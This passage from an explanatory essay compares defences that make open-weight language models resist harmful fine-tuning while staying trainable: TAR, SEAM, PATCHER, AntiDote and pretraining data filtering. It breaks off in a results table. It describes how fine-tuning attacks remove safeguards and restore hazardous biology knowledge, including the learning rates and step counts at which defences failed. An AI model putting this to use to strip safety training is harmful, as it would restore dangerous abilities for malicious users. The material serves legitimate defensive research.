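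Huang and colleagues mention several ways to keep the protected part in place, including freezing it, encrypting it and merging it with neighbouring layers. Freezing is a setting in the user's own software, which the user can turn off. Encryption could work if the model ran only on hardware that kept the key from its owner, but then the model would not be open-weight in the usual sense.

Merging suits an open release better. The developer would train a single block to do the work of both the second component and the layer after it, so there would be no separate part to remove. Huang and colleagues describe their trial of merging as preliminary and say it may make removal harder. Until someone measures how much harder, the gate makes more sense for a company that runs the fine-tuning on its own machines.

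### Related subjects are the hardest to separate

When harmful and harmless data are alike, a change meant to protect harmless training can make harmful training easier too. In the example with two numbers, the harmless data still have 100 and 1 on the diagonal, but the harmful data now have 100 and 4. Dividing the first number by 10 divides the first diagonal entry by 100. This lowers the harmless condition number from 100 to 1, but it also lowers the harmful one from 25 to 4.

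No other choice of features solves the problem. The two datasets vary equally in the first direction, and the harmful data vary four times as much as the harmless data in the second, so the harmful condition number can be at most four times the harmless one. A developer who insisted on a condition number of 1,000 for the harmful task would have to accept at least 250 for the harmless task. If the datasets varied in exactly the same way, the two numbers would always be equal. Zheng and colleagues similarly note that no features can serve both aims if the main directions of the two datasets line up perfectly.

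The Hessian in their theory also depends only on the inputs, not the answers, so two tasks with the same inputs have the same condition number. A website that trains a classifier to recognise threats would be slowed exactly as much as someone who trains one on the same messages to pick out the most frightening. Language models are more flexible, since the answer is part of the text they process. But a company that wants to improve a model's refusals trains it on harmful questions with safe answers, and an attacker would use the same questions.

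Huang and colleagues found the same problem in a real model. They built gates for Qwen from growing numbers of BeaverTails examples, each time with a threshold that blocked 95% of the harmful ones. With about 200 harmful examples, all the harmless examples still got through. With 500, only a little over 60% did. Each kind of harm the developer added to the collection covered more of the space that harmless data also use. They regard this overlap as a fundamental limit on the method, since a gate that generalizes to more kinds of harm leaves the model less trainable on harmless data.

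Some evidence suggests that harmful training can be slowed selectively. The linear method worked for all 90 pairings of handwritten digits, although many digits look alike. BECON also worked when 10% of the training data was harmful examples from a different collection. The model gave harmful answers to between 2.5% and 3.0% of malicious prompts, compared with 11% to 16% after ordinary safety training, and it learned the harmless tasks slightly better. A defence can evidently distinguish harmful requests broadly from film reviews, but the distinction between advice on treating a poisoning and advice on causing one is much finer because both need the same chemistry.

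Harmful training sometimes can't be slowed without slowing legitimate training, because both can use the same data. A company that wants to fix its own software and a criminal who wants to break into someone else's could train a model on the same examples of security flaws. The gradients would be identical, so no measurement inside the model could tell the two apart, and the developer would have to decide whether to block both or neither.

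## Can a model be trained in advance to resist only harmful fine-tuning?

BECON prepares a model for one small step of harmful training at a time, but an attacker can take hundreds of steps. Before a model is released, other defences simulate longer runs of harmful fine-tuning and change the weights until those runs fail. In principle, a developer could also simulate harmless fine-tuning and change the weights so that it succeeds.

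Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues introduced this approach in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023). They looked for starting weights that would make a model easy to train for harmless tasks but hard to train for a harmful one. They tested this in a small experiment with a BERT-style model, an early kind of language model used mostly to classify text. The harmful task was to work out a person's gender from a short biography, and the harmless task was to work out their profession. The defence largely prevented the harmful task and left the model able to do the harmless one. This is encouraging because both tasks use the same biographies, so a defence that simply made the model bad at reading them would have failed. But Wang, Zhu and Wang note in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (2025) that such models remain vulnerable to harmful training with a high learning rate or a lot of data.

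### Two loops

Defences of this kind use two nested loops. The inner loop simulates an attack by copying the current weights and fine-tuning the copy on harmful data. The outer loop measures how harmful the copy has become, then changes the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would produce a less harmful model. The developer then discards the copy and repeats the process, often hundreds of times.

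A toy model shows why it helps to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning. The model's output is the product of two weights, ab, and represents a harmful skill that the attacker wants to raise from about 0 to 1. The attacker uses half the squared error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.1. If the weights start at a = 1 and b = 0, the output passes 0.5 after six steps. If they start at a = b = 0.01, it takes 48 steps. Before training, the outputs are 0 and 0.0001, so a developer would see almost no difference between the two models. After ten simulated steps, the outputs are 0.76 and 0.0007, and the second model is clearly the safer one to release.

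Suppose the model also has a harmless skill, ac, which should stay at 1. The developer can keep it there by setting c to 100 when a is 0.01. But the model will learn new harmless skills slowly. A customer who wants to teach it one, ad, starting from d = 0.01, needs the same 48 steps as the attacker.

An objective that covers resistance, stability and trainability therefore needs three terms:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_{\text{resist}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big) + \ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta) + \ell_{\text{learn}}\big(\text{tune}(\theta)\big)$$

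attack(θ) stands for the weights after simulated harmful fine-tuning, and tune(θ) for the weights after simulated harmless fine-tuning. The first term is low if the attacked copy is still safe. The second term, for stability, is low if the model does harmless tasks well as released. Only the third term rewards trainability, because it measures how well the model does a harmless task after being fine-tuned on it.

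*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses the first two terms to protect image classifiers and image generators. The developer chooses a restricted task, such as predicting people's sexual orientation, and simulates up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning on it. The second term maintains performance on the model's original task. The paper reports that fine-tuning a protected model for a restricted task took about as much effort as training one from scratch, or more. But a model that did its original task perfectly and could never learn another would also satisfy this objective.

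### How TAR works

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied the two loops to large language models. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with an ordinary safeguard. To block knowledge of biological weapons, for example, TAR first trains the model so that hazardous text produces activations resembling fixed random vectors. This step alone lowered the model's score on biosecurity questions from 70.5% to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but harmful fine-tuning raised it back to 61.6% on average.

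The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove. In each round, TAR fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, in most cases on hazardous text. It stops at intervals, such as every fourth step, and measures how well the copy still resists on a separate batch of hazardous text. It then combines the gradients from these measurements with one from harmless text and updates the original weights. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds with the objective

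$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over the simulated attacks, and the two λs set the weight of each term. The retain loss has two parts:

$$\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \ell_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_{\theta}(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x) \rVert^2$$

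Here x is harmless text, and ℓ_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting it. The second part measures how far the activations h have moved from those of θ₀, the model at the end of the first stage. Both parts use the weights before any simulated fine-tuning, so they protect stability, but TAR has no term for trainability.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss, ℓ_TR, mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's own loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this with a large language model, the loss rose sharply for the first few simulated steps and then fell quickly, so the rest of the attack succeeded. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens. At maximum entropy, the model's output is random. In one 1,000-step attack on the finished model, the attacker's loss never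 fell below 7, which means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of less than 0.1%.

TAR also relies on an approximation. The outer loop has to know how a change in the starting weights would affect the copy at the end of the attack. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent, the exact answer is

$$\nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(\theta_T) = (I - \eta H_0)(I - \eta H_1)\cdots(I - \eta H_{T-1})\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T)$$

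Here θ_T is the copy's weights after T steps, H_t is the Hessian of the attacker's loss at step t, and I is the identity matrix. The full calculation takes too much compute for a large model, so TAR leaves out the brackets and applies the final gradient directly to the starting weights. In a direction with a curvature of 100, at a learning rate of 0.00002, each bracket equals 0.998. Over 64 steps they multiply to 0.88, so leaving them out introduces little error. Over 500 steps they multiply to 0.37, and the approximation is much worse.

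Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 kinds of harmful fine-tuning, most of which ran for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. The questions on the blocked subject come from WMDP, a test of expert knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks, and the others come from unrelated MMLU subjects.

| Blocked subject | Blocked questions, without TAR | With TAR | With TAR, after harmful fine-tuning | Other subjects, without and with TAR |
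|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3, 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2, 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2, 60.7 |

Resistance was strong in these tests, though independent researchers later found it less reliable. The defense greatly reduced stability, lowering accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised the biosecurity model's accuracy on other subjects to 62.5%, but it also raised the model's score on the blocked questions after harmful fine-tuning to 39.9%.

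TAR did less well at protecting refusals. After harmful fine-tuning, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### Learning economics

Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two protected models on economics texts to see whether customers could still train them. They made two passes through the data in batches of 32, with a learning rate of 0.000002. They then tested the models on the high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions in MMLU.

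After training on economics, the model with blocked biosecurity knowledge improved from 59.7% to 64.7% in economics, and its score on the blocked subject rose slightly, from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model with blocked chemical knowledge improved from 58.6% to 62.8% in economics and fell from 28.4% to 27.5% on the blocked subject. So TAR doesn't prevent all learning, and the economics training didn't bring back much of the hazardous knowledge.

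The test shows little about how much trainability TAR preserves, because Tamirisa and colleagues did not train an unprotected model for comparison. An unprotected model might have gained the same five points or many more, and it might have needed fewer steps. Some or all of the gain in economics could also be relearning, because the biosecurity defence had lowered the model's score by 12.6 points across subjects outside biology. Regaining lost knowledge is useful, but it is weaker evidence of trainability than learning something the original model never knew.

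The learning rate was also very low, at a tenth of the rate in the 1,000-step attack and a fortieth of the rate in the GEM tests of Representation Noising. Training at such a low rate is less likely to damage the safeguard. If a customer trained at a more usual rate, the model might learn economics faster, but the training might also weaken the safeguard or make the model unstable.

Economics also has little to do with biological or chemical weapons, so this test doesn't show that a biology department could train the biosecurity model on genetics papers. The result is good evidence that one protected model can learn something about a distant subject under gentle training.

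### When honest data overlap with the blocked subject

Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR stops harmful fine-tuning from restoring the blocked knowledge, the fine-tuning also leaves the model bad at other subjects. They consider this acceptable for attackers, who are responsible for preserving the model's abilities. But they warn that honest users must keep hazardous text out of their data or risk getting a poor model, which could make TAR harder to use.

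It is hard to keep text on the blocked subjects out of training data. After publishing the first version of their work, Tamirisa and colleagues found a significant amount of it in their own collection of supposedly harmless instructions, even though they had designed the defence and knew exactly what they were trying to exclude. A hospital with 50,000 medical notes is unlikely to do better, particularly if the developer keeps the list of blocked material private.

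The protection also has to survive harmless training, which it did poorly in an early version of TAR. When harmless fine-tuning came before harmful fine-tuning, the biosecurity score returned to 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues added this sequence to the simulated attacks, the score fell to 29.7%.

That success suggests that developers can train in quite specific properties by simulating them. They could presumably also simulate honest customers and reward the model for learning from them, which is what the missing third term would do. The main obstacle may be computing power. TAR needed eight high-end chips for a model with 8 billion parameters, and every simulated customer would add another training run. The developer would also have to choose which customers to simulate, and a model that learned economics easily in simulation might still learn genetics slowly.

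### Making harmful training ruin the model

In TAR, damage to the model's other abilities is a side effect of resisting, whereas SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is designed to cause it. Wang and colleagues try to ensure that an attacker's training is either too gentle to make the model harmful or so intensive that it makes the model useless.

SEAM compares two gradients, g_h from harmful examples and g_b from harmless ones. After one small step of harmful training, the loss on harmless examples is approximately

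$$L_b(\theta - \eta\, g_h) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_h^{\top} g_b$$

When the gradients g_h and g_b point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and harmful training also improves harmless performance. Harmful training worsens harmless performance when they point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative. For example, if both gradients have length 5 and point in exactly opposite directions, a harmful training step with η = 0.01 raises the harmless loss by about 0.25.

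In simplified form, the loss that SEAM minimizes is

$$L = -\,\ell_{\text{harmful}} + \alpha\, \ell_{\text{refusal}} + \beta \cos(g_h, g_b)$$

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so lowering it makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model. The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage along the way. The second term trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also preserved the model's general abilities, which fell almost to the level of guessing without it.

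SEAM's inner loop is far shorter than TAR's. To estimate how the cosine would change, SEAM moves the weights a tiny distance along a mixture of the two gradients and computes the gradients again, without simulating a full attack.

Wang and colleagues mainly tested SEAM on Llama-2-7B. In the main attack, they fine-tuned the protected model for 250 steps on 1,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, 0.0002, the model's average score on four general benchmarks fell from 50.9% to below 30%. SEAM also worked against kinds of harm that the developer had left out. When SEAM used seven categories of harmful questions and the attack used the other seven, the average score fell to 26.6% at the same learning rate.

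Harmless fine-tuning should be unaffected, at least at first. The approximation also works with the two gradients swapped, so a step of harmless training lowers the harmless loss and, if the gradients are opposed, raises the harmful one. The results are consistent with this. After fine-tuning on film reviews, news articles and school mathematics, the SEAM model's accuracy was within 1.5 points of the unprotected model's. On AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following, it scored 3.3 points higher. These comparisons are more informative than TAR's economics test because they include an unprotected model. However, they show only final scores, and none of the tasks is close to the harmful data.

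### Who would set off SEAM's trap by accident?

In SEAM's most useful test of trainability, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned protected and unprotected models on 2,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with suitable answers. They then measured how often each model wrongly refused safe questions from another collection. The rate of wrong refusals fell from 24% to 14% for the unprotected model and from 16% to 8% for the SEAM model. The SEAM model still refused 98% of unsafe questions, compared with 90% for the unprotected one, and its general abilities did not suffer.

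The protected model did well in this experiment, one of the few to use harmless training near the boundary. But the experiment measured refusals, not whether the model had learned to answer questions about medicines or weapons correctly. It also used LoRA, and Wang and colleagues describe LoRA attacks as relatively weak and say they don't make the model self-destruct. Full fine-tuning on the same questions would be a harder test.

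A small amount of harmful data may not ruin an honest user's SEAM model. Wang and colleagues mixed harmful examples into ordinary instructions and trained at one of the milder settings. With 20% harmful data, the SEAM model averaged 50.8% on general benchmarks, almost the same as before training, and its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. The result might be different at a higher learning rate, where purely harmful data damage the model much more.

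People who need harmful examples for a legitimate job are most at risk. A company that builds a filter for abusive messages might train a model to write realistic ones for testing, and its data could set off the trap just as an attacker's would. If the model collapsed, the company could download a fresh copy and lose only the time and computing power it had spent, but it still couldn't use that model for the job.

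SEAM worked on categories that were not in its training data, which makes this problem harder to avoid. Customers can't rely on a list of banned subjects to tell which data are safe to use.

### Making the simulations cheaper

Simulating long attacks takes a lot of compute, and two newer methods reduce it in different ways. *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) replaces the simulated training run with a second neural network. This network takes the main model's activations for a harmful request and directly produces a LoRA adapter meant to make the model answer. The two models take turns training, so the attacks improve along with the defence.

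AntiDote calculates the loss for harmless abilities after removing the harmful adapter. Sanyal and colleagues argue that this keeps the aims of preserving those abilities and resisting harmful fine-tuning from interfering with each other. This is a sensible way to preserve what the model can do at release, but the loss, like TAR's retain loss, doesn't measure what the model can learn later.

After fine-tuning on four benchmarks, including MMLU and school mathematics, models protected with AntiDote had an average accuracy of 66.4%, compared with 66.2% for models with ordinary safety training. The fine-tuning data were 20% harmful, so this tests how well models learn a harmless task during an attack. The similar scores suggest that AntiDote does little to obstruct that learning, but without scores from before fine-tuning, it isn't clear how much any of the models learned. AntiDote had the highest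 accuracy among seven methods on eight of ten models of different sizes, usually by less than a percentage point.

The second method, PATCHER, comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026). It runs a long simulated attack once and reuses the result. In each of 15 rounds, it fine-tunes a copy on harmful data for 300 steps and records δ, the total change in the weights. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps with the loss

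$$L = \alpha\, \ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta + \delta) + (1 - \alpha)\, \ell_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

The loss ℓ_safe is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. With α = 0.5, the model must do so both with its current weights and with the attack's changes added to them. The whole procedure takes 4,500 simulated attack steps, whereas running a new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

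PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps and much more with 300, but steps beyond 300 added less. After fine-tuning on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems, a small Qwen model with PATCHER answered 18.2% of the harmful requests in one collection, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER did not noticeably lower the model's mathematics score, which was 29.6% after full fine-tuning.

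With LoRA, the same protected model did much worse at mathematics. It scored 16.6% with adapters of rank 32 (the number of columns in the first thin matrix) and 20.0% with rank 128. LoRA often needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and these tests used 0.00001 for both, so the defence may not have caused the whole gap. But *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* plausibly attributes the gap to the defence. PATCHER teaches a model to behave the same way when its weights change, so the limited changes an adapter can make may be too weak to teach it anything useful.

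If that is right, training a model to resist changes to its weights will tend to make it less trainable, unless the developer also trains it to respond to useful changes. PATCHER's loss has no term for this. It uses only safe answers to harmful requests and includes no harmless tasks.

PATCHER's other evidence on harmless training is weaker. After training on programming examples mixed with harmful data, the protected model scored 29.8% on MMLU, and the model with ordinary safety training scored 26.0%. Guessing gives about 25%, and MMLU doesn't measure whether either model had learned to program.

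The table lists the training tests for the four defences designed for large language models. Scores are percentages, measured after fine-tuning unless the table gives both before and after scores.

| Defence | Harmless training | Protected model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, biosecurity | Economics texts | 59.7 before, 64.7 after | None |
| TAR, chemical security | Economics texts | 58.6 before, 62.8 after | None |
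| SEAM | Film reviews | 94.4 | 94.0, unprotected |
| SEAM | News articles | 89.7 | 90.0, unprotected |
| SEAM | School mathematics | 17.3 | 18.8, unprotected |
| SEAM | Following instructions | 43.7 | 40.4, unprotected |
| SEAM | Sensitive but harmless questions | Wrong refusals: 16 before, 8 after | Wrong refusals: 24 before, 14 after, unprotected |
| AntiDote | Four benchmarks, with 20% harmful data | 66.4 on average | 66.2, ordinary safety training |
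| PATCHER | School mathematics, with 20% harmful data | 29.6 with full fine-tuning, 16.6 and 20.0 with LoRA | Similar with full fine-tuning, ordinary safety training |

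## Does leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining avoid the conflict?

TAR and SEAM start with a model that has already learned dangerous knowledge and try to stop later training from bringing it out. A developer can instead remove texts on a dangerous subject before pretraining, so the model never learns it. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which should take much more data than recovering knowledge still in the weights.

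Filtering the data changes what the model knows but not the training process. It doesn't raise the curvature, block gradients or simulate attacks, so the model should learn an unrelated task, such as sorting insurance claims, as quickly as any other model. The conflict between resistance and trainability remains, but it should be limited to the blocked subject and anything else the filter removes.

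### Removing texts about biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject and build a blocklist of 6,178 terms. Their strong filter removed every document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Their weak filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it rated as harmless, so only 5.0% were removed. Even when the classifier checked both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

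They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP's biology questions, except those that three other models could all answer without seeing the question. In a second version, the model doesn't see the answer choices, and its answer is the choice it gives the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% in both versions.

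| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat questions, choices shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Biothreat questions, choices hidden | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

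When the answer choices were hidden, the filtered models did no better, or barely better, than guessing. Their general scores hardly fell, while TAR's average loss was 10.6 points.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related papers for up to 10,000 steps, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. The filtered models were the most resistant in every comparison but one, and they withstood more than ten times as much training as models with defences added after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because they considered it too compute-intensive and delicate to run.

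They don't claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. The run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone who can do that can run a few thousand more steps. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than compute, since building the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000. All these runs used a single learning rate, while a later retest of a filtered model tried several.

### Can a filtered model still learn other things?

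O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with otherwise identical settings. The filtered models' biothreat scores didn't change, so a customer could train a filtered model on ordinary text without accidentally weakening its protection. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence added after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations for harmful text.

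But this test measures whether the safeguard survives, not whether filtered models learn new skills as well as unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues don't report how well either model learned to predict the articles. Those results might not have revealed a difference anyway, because the models had already seen Wikipedia in pretraining and probably had little room to improve.

In a closer test from the same paper, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 98,764 documents of multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the blocklist caught. They wanted to check that the filtered model's low scores weren't due to unfamiliarity with the format. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score rose from 51.9% to 61.6%, and the filtered model's rose from 54.1% to 61.7%. Their MMLU scores fell slightly, by 2.1 and 3.2 points respectively.

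The LAMBADA result is reasonable evidence that filtering leaves ordinary training intact, since both models ended up at the same level. But LAMBADA is only one task, and the training was not meant to teach it. The main reason to expect filtered models to remain trainable is still that nothing in the method should impair training. That argument is stronger here than for any defence that deliberately makes weights hard to change, but researchers could easily test it directly because the models are public.

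### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filters miss some documents, and a model can pick up parts of a subject from texts about something else. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, therefore use some of the removed documents as negative examples. Ordinary pretraining continues on the filtered data, but every 50 steps they add one that raises the loss on medical documents. In simplified form, this step is

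$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\, \nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here η is the current pretraining learning rate, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The extra steps increase the compute required by about 2%.

Glarou and Jaggi use medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, an idea they took from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Rathi and Radford chose medicine because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. A classifier ranks documents by medical content, and the developer removes the highest-ranked 20% of the text. The suppression steps use only the top 5%.

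Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers and counting the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives results for models with about 1 billion parameters. Token filtering, from Rathi and Radford, hides medical words and phrases but keeps the rest of the document. RMU changes the filtered model after pretraining so that medical text produces activations close to a random vector. Losses are relative to the unfiltered model, and higher is worse.

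| | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of medical papers needed | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |
| Loss on retained text | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Loss on general questions | +0.03 | +0.12 | +0.16 | +0.16 |
| Loss on biology questions | +0.44 | +1.01 | +1.13 | +0.59 |
| Loss on medical questions | +1.27 | +3.04 | +4.69 | +4.09 |

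DETER needed over 20 times as many tokens as document filtering alone. Its loss on the retained text was only 0.03 higher than with filtering alone, but the difference was larger on answers to questions. On correct general answers, its loss was 0.16 higher than the unfiltered model's, which means it typically gives each token about 85% of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it, compared with 97% after filtering alone. For biology answers, the figures are 55% with DETER and 64% with filtering alone.

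Strengthening the suppression at first adds a lot of resistance while raising the loss on retained text only a little. Beyond a certain strength, that loss keeps rising but resistance hardly improves. Larger models were more resistant at the same loss, and the advantage over filtering grew from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. However, Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest model and pretrained each model only once.

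The ratio of 20 compares two small token budgets, as Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge. At 40,960 tokens per step, the filtered model caught up in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51 steps, which used 0.010% as many tokens as pretraining.

Filtered models resisted fine-tuning for thousands of steps in one study but only three in another, probably in part because the studies used different measures. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes little data, while answering WMDP questions requires facts. Results for the 521-million-parameter models support this. The filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers without getting any better at medicine. At that point, its loss on medical questions was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, slightly more than the 1.37 gap before fine-tuning.

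### What would a hospital lose?

No developer would block medicine in a real release, but using it as the stand-in for dangerous knowledge makes the burden on honest users easy to see. A hospital that wants a medical model would train it on the same papers as the attacker in this experiment, so any extra training that DETER requires would be the same for both. The hospital would also compare the model with an unfiltered one, which reaches the target without further training.

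At this scale, neither a hospital nor an attacker would find 2 million tokens an obstacle. But the hospital would need far more to get a useful medical model. When the 521-million-parameter DETER model had caught up with the unfiltered model on medical papers, its loss on medical questions was still 2.32 higher. Nobody has measured how much training would close that gap.

Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. The document-filtered model of the same size matched an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less.

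Retraining a suppressed model may also damage its other abilities. While the 521-million-parameter DETER model was catching up on medical papers, its loss on general questions rose by 0.43. The filtered model's loss rose by 0.09, over much less training. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rates that reached the target fastest, so slower retraining might do less damage. They fine-tuned DETER models only on medicine, so it is also unknown whether the models learn other subjects, such as film reviews or insurance claims, normally. The argument that filtering leaves training alone is weaker for DETER, because the suppression steps change how the model trains.

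Filtering can also affect people who never train the model. Rathi and Radford's filtered models often gave confident but nonsensical answers to health questions, in one case describing bone cysts as bacteria. A developer would want such a model to decline instead. After refusal training, the model with token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. The model with document filtering refused both kinds at almost the same rate.

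A hospital that retrains a filtered model on the blocked subject and publishes the result also spares malicious users that training. If someone instead unlocks a model to sort insurance claims, a malicious user still has to do the harmful training. The risk depends on how many honest users need the blocked subject. Far more people need medicine than need detailed knowledge of how to make viruses more infectious, though vaccine developers and biosecurity researchers may need some of that knowledge.

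### How narrowly can a filter be drawn?

The filters in these experiments remove much more than their targets. On a test set that included web pages, the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets. That share was probably lower in real pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues also built a more lenient filter, which removes only documents the classifier rates as more likely than not to be dangerous. It removed 0.94% of the main pretraining documents, compared with 8.4% for the blocklist. If the classifier was roughly right, almost nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed had little to do with biological threats.

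Some of the terms on the list, such as "inactivated vaccine", "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells), explain why. Even the classifier approved removing papers on Crohn's disease, hepatitis B and lung transplant rejection, as well as a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. It also approved removing a report on oil prices and an article on a basketball tournament, both of which mentioned COVID-19.

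Wrongly removing a basketball article does no harm, but a company that wants to fine-tune a filtered model for transplant medicine might need more training data, because the model was pretrained on fewer papers on the subject. The general benchmarks in the table can't measure this loss, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't test how quickly a filtered model learns immunology or vaccine science. They expect better classifiers to remove fewer documents by mistake.

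A narrower filter also misses more. Glarou and Jaggi's filter removed 99% of medical documents, but 55% of the documents it removed weren't medical. At a threshold that balanced wrongly removed documents against missed ones, 15% of medical documents would have stayed in. They chose the wider filter because a model can learn a good deal from even a few missed documents.

Filtering words and phrases instead of whole documents makes this trade-off less severe. For example, in an article about hydroponic farming that mentions food poisoning, a token filter can hide the few words about disease and keep the rest. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering consistently reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. In their 1.8-billion-parameter models, token filtering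 brought scores on two medical exams close to chance, lowered biology scores slightly, and didn't lower scores in other subjects. In the DETER table, token filtering reduced biology ability more than document filtering did, but it also removed much more medical ability, so those results don't contradict Rathi and Radford's.

Even with a perfect classifier, someone has to decide where a subject ends. Glarou and Jaggi count human anatomy, virology and neurology as medicine, but not psychiatry, epidemiology or pregnancy. These choices hardly matter when medicine is only a stand-in for a dangerous subject, but for a subject that is actually dangerous, they determine which researchers can use the model as released and which have to train it on their own field first.

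### What filtering can't do

A developer has to choose which subjects to exclude before pretraining, which is the most expensive part of building a model. If a new danger is discovered afterwards, or the filter removed too much, the developer has to pretrain again or rely on defences for finished models. A company that adapts someone else's open-weight model can't filter the pretraining data.

Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. A model needs specific facts to help with a biological weapon, and those facts come from a small share of its training documents, but it can write abuse or attempt to answer a harmful request without them. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models with 1.7 billion parameters, one of which other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to harmful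 fine-tuning than the other, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. A developer worried about people removing refusals would therefore gain little from filtering.

Finally, users can supply the missing facts themselves. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An honest user, such as a hospital, could therefore put reference documents in the prompt and might not need to train the model. Malicious users could do the same, although someone who can find the right document may not need a model's help to understand it.

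Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely stopped it from using such documents. But every combination of defenses failed when the model was fine-tuned before the same test.

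## Do defences that keep a model trainable still resist?

Filtering the pretraining data appears not to interfere with unrelated training, and TAR, SEAM and PATCHER allow at least some of it. It is less clear how well these defences resist harmful fine-tuning, because most of the evidence comes from their designers. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps. When a second team tested the defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also gives a figure of several hundred.

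### Ten defences at five learning rates

The paper that introduced SpecDef also compares earlier defences. Rosati and colleagues retrained ten protected models on the biology they were supposed to lack and counted the steps until each answered more than 60% of WMDP's biology questions. The longest runs lasted 510 steps. Nine of the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a different defence, and the tenth was the model from *Deep Ignorance* pretrained on strongly filtered data. The table shows the average number of steps over three runs for six of the ten models at each learning rate.

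| Defence | Score at start | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.000008 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
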